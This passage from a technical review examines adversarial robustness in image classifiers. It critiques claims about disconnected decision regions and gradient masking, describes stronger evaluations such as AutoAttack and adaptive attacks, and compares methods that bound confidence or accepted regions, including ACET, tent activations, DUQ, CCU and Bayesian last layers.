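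Le concludes that the architecture improves robustness partly by allowing several disconnected regions. He never measured whether any network's regions were connected, and nothing forced his baseline to have connected ones, since its first layer is far wider than the input. The order of the gains also gives his explanation little support. Of the changes to the units, adding the minimum produced the largest gain under BIM, but a typical first-layer unit's accepted region was still connected at that stage. Elliptical units were the first that could easily accept several separate regions, and replacing the minimum with them lowered accuracy in four of the five attack columns. This comparison isn't decisive, because a whole network can have disconnected regions even if its single units don't, and Le suspects that the elliptical units were harder to train.

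Le's significance tests compare batches of 100 test images, not separately trained networks, so they show that two particular networks differ but not that the difference would persist after retraining. The spread in the noise test suggests that it might not.

### Le's case against the linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up. Le agrees that ReLog's advantage over ReLU fits this explanation, but he raises two objections. First, elliptical units are curved everywhere, yet they mostly did worse than the minimums they replaced. Second, maximums and minimums are both piecewise linear, but adding the maximum raised BIM accuracy only from 0.01 to 0.03, while then adding the minimum raised it to 0.16.

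He proposes looking instead at how much the output changes when the input changes by a small but finite amount, Δy = f(x + Δx) − f(x). In his account, curvature makes ReLog and elliptical units more stable, taking the minimum of linear functions helps near where two of them cross, and taking the maximum can help or harm.

This is only partly right. Elliptical units and minimums are concave before the activation function, and a concave function rises by less than a linear estimate but falls by more. At x = 0.5, for example, 1 − x² has a slope of −1, so the linear estimate for a step of 0.3 is a change of 0.3 in either direction. The value actually rises by 0.21 for a step to the left and falls by 0.39 for a step to the right. The curvature therefore helps an attacker who wants to switch off a unit that supports the correct class.

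ReLog has a better claim to stability because its slope never exceeds 1, so with the same weights its output never changes by more than ReLU's would. Training can undo this advantage by making the weights larger. In later work reviewed in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), activation functions with lower curvature were more robust, which also conflicts with Le's view that more curvature means more stability.

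The objections to linearity are based on small differences under a five-step attack, and one comes from a network that probably hadn't trained well. They justify testing the hypothesis further but don't refute it.

### Gradient masking

A similar argument had already failed. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) followed the linearity hypothesis and pushed units into the flat parts of their activation functions. They reported error rates of only 2–7% on attacked MNIST images.

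Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained such networks themselves. A flattened sigmoid network kept 96.6% accuracy under a one-step attack, but the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of images, so the attack left those images unchanged. They computed the gradient again on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, which gave almost the same outputs without rounding the gradient to zero. The same attack with this gradient reduced accuracy to 1.7%.

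This is an example of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Masking can be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree.

ReLog's slope shrinks too slowly to cause quite the same failure. Local units carry a different risk, because the better a design isolates its regions, the harder they are to find by following gradients, whether or not they are close to real images. For example, the unit with two discs centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) is off at the origin and has zero gradient there. An attack that starts at the origin therefore has no gradient to follow, although moving slightly more than 1 to either side would switch the unit on. A maximum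 also passes on the gradient of only its largest term, so the other pieces don't affect the attack's direction.

Le considers gradient masking unlikely in his networks because he trained them by standard backpropagation, which needs useful gradients. He adds that the one-step attack and SPSA were generally no more effective than the iterative attacks, whereas masking often makes them more effective.

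The first reply is weak because gradients that work for training can still fail for attacks. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small, fully differentiable network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it by backpropagation for at most one epoch. A standard attack with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, but an attack that bypassed the gradient masking succeeded almost every time.

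His second reply uses two of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, and they caution that the list may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes, one version kept 70.3% accuracy under a standard attack, compared with 65.4% without the noise. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 62.7%. Le's networks aren't random, so this weakness doesn't apply, but the absence of the five signs doesn't rule out obfuscated gradients.

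His own results also contain one of the other signs. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, because it can turn the image into one of another class. C&W has no fixed limit in its usual form, but 47% of images survived it in the network with elliptical units. In the same row, only 22% survived SPSA. The most likely explanation is that 50 iterations weren't enough for C&W to finish its search. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

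BIM found the most errors on MNIST in every row, which is evidence against severe masking. But its five steps may miss errors that a longer search would find, so even its figures are only upper limits on robustness.

### What a stronger test would require

The usual minimum is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines three gradient attacks with 100 iterations per run and Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients. One of the gradient attacks replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident, with

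−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i)/(z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so a network can't hide its gradients by making its scores very large. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, they found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

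They don't present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. Boytsov and colleagues built a random ensemble of masked networks that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an attack that targets a subtler form of masking and outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks and argued that designing such attacks can't be automated. One of the defences, like Le's, replaced the activation function. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input made the scores jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% on attacked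 CIFAR-10 images. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image reduced this to 0.16%.

For Le's network, an adaptive test could include these steps:

1. Run AutoAttack, then repeat the gradient attacks with more iterations and many random starting points.
2. Keep the trained weights, but compute the gradients with a smaller β and weaker squared terms, as in the early stages of Le's training. Check every resulting image on the original network. Athalye and colleagues note that this kind of substitution can also help when a network is already differentiable.
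3. Average the gradient over many points around the image, so that the attack can detect pieces of a region that are off at the image itself.
4. Choose a real image from another class and search for a small change that reproduces its hidden-layer outputs. The target then activates the units of a distant piece, even if they are off at the starting image.
5. Increase the allowed change until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is failing and the earlier figures are too high.

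### Robust classifiers in 2026

The standard test on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network scores 0% on this test. Le normalised his CIFAR-10 pixels and doesn't state the scale for his limit of 0.3, so his figures aren't directly comparable with results on the standard test.

By late 2020, the best entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) had reached 65.87%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 98 models from the same leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. They averaged 53.44% under AutoAttack, and the best reached 75.28%. That model's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, 5.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

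All 98 rely on adversarial training rather than on local units or disconnected regions. To set the record, Amini and colleagues also changed the units. They took an adversarially trained network that already scored 73.71% and inserted a step before each activation function. The step replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average and leaves other values unchanged, so small disturbances near the average have no effect. The step also has zero slope there, so it may mask gradients, and an adaptive attack should bypass it when computing them. The step accounts for at most 1.57 points of the record.

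New designs without this kind of support still tend to fail. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that the defence had severe gradient masking and that adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

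*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow, and that protection against one kind of change doesn't carry over to others. The leaderboard scores cover only small changes to real images, so even the most robust classifier on the list could fail Le's noise test.

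## Other ways to separate or bound class regions

A classifier that must assign every input to one class can bound every class region except one. In the example with two cat islands in an endless sea, the sea is the dog region, so bounding it too would require another answer for most of the sea. A designer can train a background class, reject inputs on which the network has low confidence, or reject inputs too far from the training data.

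A reject rule leaves the decision region unchanged but accepts inputs from only part of it. That part can be bounded or disconnected even if the decision region is unbounded and connected.

The simplest rule accepts class j when its softmax probability exceeds a threshold t. In the narrow leaky ReLU networks of Theorem 3.10, this rule can't separate anything. The probability exceeds t exactly when

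Σ_{k≠j} exp(f_k(x) − f_j(x)) < 1/t − 1.

Each difference f_k − f_j is a linear function of the last hidden layer's output plus a constant. The sum is therefore convex in that output, and the outputs that satisfy the inequality form an open convex set. The proof of Theorem 3.10 shows that the inputs mapped into any open convex set in the last hidden layer form a connected set, so the accepted region is connected at every threshold. A softmax threshold usually can't bound a ReLU network's accepted regions either, because confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray.

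Of the remedies below, only widening a layer comes with a comparison of decision regions before and after the change. Experiments on the other methods measured accuracy, confidence or resistance to attack, so we can only infer their effect on whether regions are connected from how the methods work.

### Widening a layer

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* recommends more units than inputs, at least in the first hidden layer. This targets connection, and it also makes bounded regions possible. In the plane, three ReLU units are enough to bound a class:

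f_other − f_class = max(x_1 − 1, 0) + max(x_2 − 1, 0) + max(−x_1 − x_2 − 1, 0) − 0.1.

The sum grows in every direction, so the class keeps only a slightly enlarged triangle.

To bound a region, the extra units must be in the first layer. If that layer has fewer than d units, its output doesn't change along the input directions in its kernel, so every region extends infinitely along them, however wide the later layers are.

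In the paper's experiment on points in the plane, a network with two hidden units gave a connected region, while one with three gave a disconnected region. The weight matrix had full rank in every attempt, so the extra unit made the separation possible, not a loss of rank. A plot is enough to determine whether the region is connected only because the input has two dimensions.

The number of weights needed to make a layer wider than its input depends on the type of layer. For MNIST, a fully connected first layer of 785 units has 615,440 weights, about four times as many as a layer of 200. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a fully connected layer one unit wider than the input would have about 22.7 billion. Convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position, so they can be wider than the input with few weights, and many already are, including ResNet-50's first layer. Researchers have still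 found paths in ImageNet classifiers of this kind between every pair of images they reported trying. Widening such a network further would therefore probably not separate its regions, since training would still be biased towards simple boundaries.

### A background class and training on noise

A background class can bound the other classes by surrounding them. This also requires width, because a theorem by Beise and colleagues shows that the background can't enclose anything if no layer is wider than the input. In a wide enough network the background can enclose the other classes, but the loss penalises gaps in it only where someone has collected background examples.

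Hein and colleagues avoid the extra class and train the network to spread its confidence evenly on noise. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds this term to the usual loss:

λ · E_z [max_k log p_k(z)],

where z is a random noise image and E_z is the average over such images. With K classes, the term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. The experiments used λ = 1, which made half of each training batch noise.

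Before each update, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) runs an attack on each noise image, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. The network then trains on the altered images instead of the originals. The attack takes 40 gradient steps, so ACET needs about as much compute as adversarial training.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. All rows except the first show average confidence.

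| Test | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on CIFAR-10 test images | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after an attack | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 images after an attack | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

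CEDA lowers the network's confidence on the noise images but not on their neighbours. ACET lowers it on both, and neither method reduces accuracy here. Their main weakness is that training on noise does not change the network's confidence on photographs that belong to other classes but look much like the training images (see the CIFAR-100 row).

The lower confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images is an unexpected benefit of ACET, since the network never trained on such images. But it isn't enough to detect them, because a real image gets higher confidence than an attacked one in only about 51% of pairs.

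Both methods change only the network's confidence. If the network gives every class exactly the same score on a noise image, that image lies at a point where all the class regions meet, and the network still labels nearby images. Without a reject threshold, every region extends as far as before.

ACET also doesn't remove high confidence far from the training data. On CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues had to multiply the pixel values of noise images by a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1 to make the network 99.9% confident. The factor stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 on MNIST. When they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the share of images with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN.

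### Tent activations

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, replaced ReLU with a function that responds only to a limited range of values:

tent(z) = max(0, δ − |z|).

A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is active only where |w·x + b| < δ, a slab between two parallel hyperplanes. The network learns the half-width δ during training.

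Open space risk, a term from earlier work on recognising unknown inputs, is the integral of a unit's response over the space far from all training samples, divided by the integral over a ball that contains the samples and their surroundings. Rozsa and Boult prove that this risk is infinite for ReLU and sigmoid units and finite for tents, but their proof integrates over z, a single number. A tent bounds a unit's response in only one direction, so in an input space with two or more dimensions the response covers a slab of infinite volume, and the same integral is infinite for tents too.

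With a whole layer of tents, almost every ray from the origin eventually leaves every slab, after which the scores stop changing. As with Le's elliptical units, the high-confidence theorem no longer applies, but the network still assigns almost all distant inputs to one class, possibly with high confidence. In a residual network, skip connections can carry the input past the tents, so the argument doesn't automatically hold.

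Tents also make it easier to separate regions, although Rozsa and Boult don't discuss this. For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden unit can have a red score of max(0, 2 − |x_1|) and a blue score of 1. It predicts red where |x_1| < 1 and blue on both sides of this band. A slight change to the weights tilts the band but doesn't join the blue half-planes. Theorem 3.10 doesn't apply, because the tent function falls as well as rises.

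Tents can easily stop learning because their gradient is zero outside the slab. Rozsa and Boult therefore put batch normalisation before every tent and kept δ between 0.05 and 1. They also applied weight decay to δ, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the decay. On MNIST, accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, was 2.4% without decay on δ, 88.4% with a decay of 0.12 and 67.6% with 0.14.

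The best tent networks averaged 91.8% accuracy on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10 across six attacks, compared with 76.8% and 41.8% for adversarial training. The tents required no extra computation, but on CIFAR-10 they lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.6% to 85.3%.

These robustness figures are probably too high. The CIFAR-10 network kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD, with a limit of 0.032 per pixel. This is far above the 75.28% that the best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached under AutoAttack at almost the same limit. The flat parts of a tent can also mask gradients, and the results show several warning signs:

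- On MNIST, the one-step attack lowered accuracy to 87.6%, slightly further than the iterative attacks did.
- Images that the one-step attack had produced on a different network lowered it to 73.9%, so an attacker did better without the tent network's own gradients.
- The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack without a fixed limit still left 95.8% of the MNIST images correctly classified.

On CIFAR-10, the same Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy to 23.7%. A fair test would need an adaptive attack, such as one that gives the flat parts a small slope when it computes gradients.

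### Radial basis units

A radial basis unit outputs exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), which decreases as the input x moves away from the centre c. A network of these units with a reject threshold can both bound its accepted regions and separate them from each other.

When a class has two units, the constant γ determines whether the accepted region is one piece or two. Suppose the units' centres are a distance D apart, and the classifier accepts an input when the sum of the units' outputs exceeds 0.5. On the hyperplane halfway between the centres, the sum is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 2 exp(−γD²/4). If this is below 0.5, no input on the hyperplane is accepted, so the accepted region has two pieces.

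In the band example, the centres of the two blue blocks are 3 apart. With γ = 0.5, the midpoint value is 0.65 and the pieces join. With γ = 1, it is 0.21, so the pieces stay apart, and each still covers its block. With γ = 2, the accepted discs have a radius of 0.59 and miss the corners of the blocks. Increasing γ separates regions, but increasing it too far rejects real examples. Choosing γ is much harder for images, because two photographs of the same dog can differ more in their pixels than a dog and a cat in the same pose.

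Such units are also hard to train. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues combined a radial basis output with a convolutional network, but researchers soon switched to softmax because the gradients vanished and the centres were unstable.

### Distance to a class centre

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, returned to this idea but measured distance between features instead of pixels. In their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a network without a softmax layer computes a feature vector f(x). Each class c has a centre e_c with n entries and its own weight matrix W_c, and its score is

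K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

The classifier picks the class with the highest score and can reject the input if that score is low. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the score falls to 0.5 when the entries of W_c f(x) differ from the centre by about 0.12 (root mean square).

To stabilise training, van Amersfoort and colleagues set each centre to a moving average of its class's features and used a separate yes-or-no loss for every class. They also had to prevent feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. For this they added the penalty

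λ(‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²,

which discourages scores that react too strongly to the input and scores that hardly react at all. On two-dimensional data, networks without the penalty stayed certain far from the training points. Penalising only strong reactions didn't help.

The researchers call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because the penalty doesn't control changes at right angles to the gradient. They also describe a case where distance-based rejection conflicts with classification. If the label depends only on x_1, the network can learn to ignore x_2, and it then accepts the input (1, 1000) as readily as (1, 0). Accepting both is right if x_2 is irrelevant, but not if x_2 is a medical measurement.

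The network trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a network assigns higher certainty to a random familiar image than to a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.906 | 94.1% |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 | 94.2% |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 0.927 | 93.2% |
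| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.933 | 95.2% (ensemble size not given) |

DUQ took 103 seconds per pass through the training data with the penalty and 27 without it, while the softmax network took 21. At test time, DUQ was 25% slower than the softmax network but about four times faster than the ensemble.

DUQ is meant to bound the accepted regions. With a ReLU network, the features eventually change at a constant rate along any ray. Unless W_c removes this change, the distance to e_c grows without limit and K_c goes to zero, so the growth that makes a softmax network confident makes DUQ reject the input. The accepted regions can still be unbounded in directions that don't affect the features, such as x_2 above.

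The method's effect on whether class regions are connected depends on the feature network. In feature space, the points with K_c above a threshold form a convex set around a single centre, even for a class with two very different kinds of image. If the feature network folds its input, this set can correspond to several separate regions in input space.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction, so its output distances stay between two fixed positive multiples of its input distances. If W_c also discards no direction, every accepted region is bounded. But if the features also have as many dimensions as the input, the network maps inputs one-to-one onto the feature space, and the inputs with K_c above a threshold form a connected set. Separating two groups within a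 class would then require a centre for each.

DUQ has since done less well than simpler methods on larger data sets. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ didn't reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The researchers attributed this to the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. With this change, DUQ scored 88.7 ± 6.3 in a test with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, against 89.6 ± 1.6 for deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). DDU trains an ordinary classifier, then fits a Gaussian to each class's features and treats inputs whose features have low density as unfamiliar.

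Both are still in use, and the software library *probly* (2026) implements them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites evidence that the reliability of this whole family depends on architecture and training settings.

### A density model with a guarantee

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, keep the softmax network and add two density models, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar ones. If r(x) is the familiar density at x divided by the unfamiliar density, and both kinds are equally likely in advance, the new probability of class k among M classes is

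(r(x) p_k(x) + 1/M) / (r(x) + 1).

With ten classes and a network that is 100% confident, the result is 99.1% at r = 100, 55% at r = 1 and 10.9% at r = 0.01.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians. The Gaussians for unfamiliar inputs must be wider than those for familiar inputs, and in training Meinke and Hein made them at least twice as wide. Far from all the centres, the narrower Gaussians shrink much faster than the wider ones, so r goes to zero and every class's probability approaches 1/M. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class's probability exceeds (1 + ε)/M. They call the method certified certain uncertainty (CCU).

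CCU doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so the decision regions and their connections stay the same. But with any reject threshold above 1/M, every accepted region is bounded, which a softmax threshold can't guarantee for a ReLU network.

The threshold can also cut a join that lies far from the training data, though not one close to it. In the band example, suppose the familiar density is three equal Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5, one at the centre of each block, and the unfamiliar density is a single Gaussian with standard deviation 5 at the origin. At the centre of a blue block, r is about 35, so confidence can reach 98.6%. The narrow leaky ReLU network joins the two blue pieces only above x_2 = 10, where r is below 10⁻⁸⁰ on the line between them, so confidence there is practically 50% however certain the original network is. A threshold of 90% therefore splits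 the accepted blue region in two, although the decision region is still connected.

The density models also make it possible to bound confidence throughout a ball around an image. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise for each data set and computed the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M. They then attacked other methods within the same balls, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. An attack succeeded if it made the network more confident than it was on a typical real test image.

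| Method | Success of the attack, CIFAR-10 | Success of the attack, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 100% | 100% | 0.873 |
| Ensemble of five | 100% | 100% | 0.882 |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 100% | 0.953 |
| ACET | 0% | 3.5% | 0.869 |
| CCU | 0% | 0% | 0.942 |

Outlier exposure resembles CEDA but uses a large collection of photographs instead of noise. CCU and this version of ACET used the same collection. On unattacked photographs (last column), outlier exposure does slightly better than CCU, though it has no guarantee. CCU's bound doesn't help much there, because a photograph of an unlisted class can lie as close to the familiar density as a photograph of a listed class. CCU's test error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for the softmax network.

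### A Bayesian last layer

A trained network has one value for each weight, although other values might fit the data almost as well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution and average the predictions over it. For two classes, let φ be the output of the last hidden layer, μ the mean weights and Σ their covariance. The averaged probability is approximately the sigmoid of

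z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Along a ray, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so z approaches a constant and confidence no longer approaches 100%. If φ = t and the weight has a mean of 0.5, confidence approaches 83% when the weight's standard deviation is 0.5 and 99.97% when the standard deviation is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore of little use if the data determine the weights precisely.

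The method takes little compute because it works on a trained network. The Laplace approximation uses the trained weights as the mean and derives the covariance from the curvature of the loss around them. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on real data. Since z has the same sign as the original score, the approximation changes only the confidence and not the labels, so the decision regions stay as connected and unbounded as before.

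Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, strengthen the guarantee. They add a random function with mean zero to each score, built from infinitely many ReLU features. For an input with N coordinates, its variance is

(σ²/3N) Σ_i |x_i|³,

where σ² sets its size. The denominator of z now grows faster than the numerator, so z goes to zero. The result also covers more than two classes, whose probabilities all approach the same value. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, setting σ² = 0.01 gives a confidence of 94% at t = 20, 80% at t = 100 and 53% at t = 10,000.

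The extension therefore improves on the plain Bayesian last layer for inputs far from the data, and it also needs no retraining. It requires data centred near the origin, where the added variance is tiny. Static made of valid pixel values may be no further from the origin than a photograph, in which case the added variance hardly affects it. For such inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues suggest adding the same kind of variance to the hidden layers' outputs.

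### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Remedy | What changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture forces regions to be connected or unbounded | Make the first hidden layer wider than the input | What regions are possible | Training may still join them |
| Groups within a class join far from the data | CCU with a reject threshold | Extent and connection of accepted regions | The decision region stays connected |
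| A path comes close to real images of another class | Adversarial training | Boundaries near the training images | It covers only the chosen kind and size of change |
| Confidence approaches 100% as inputs grow | CCU, or the infinite-feature extension if retraining is impossible | Confidence | It may not help within the valid pixel range |
| The network accepts ordinary noise | CEDA | Confidence | An attack on the noise restores high confidence |
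| The network accepts noise after an attack | ACET, or CCU for a guarantee | Confidence | ACET needs an attack at every training step |
| The network accepts photographs of unlisted classes | Outlier exposure or DDU | Confidence, or a separate rejection score | Results depend on the outlier images or the features |
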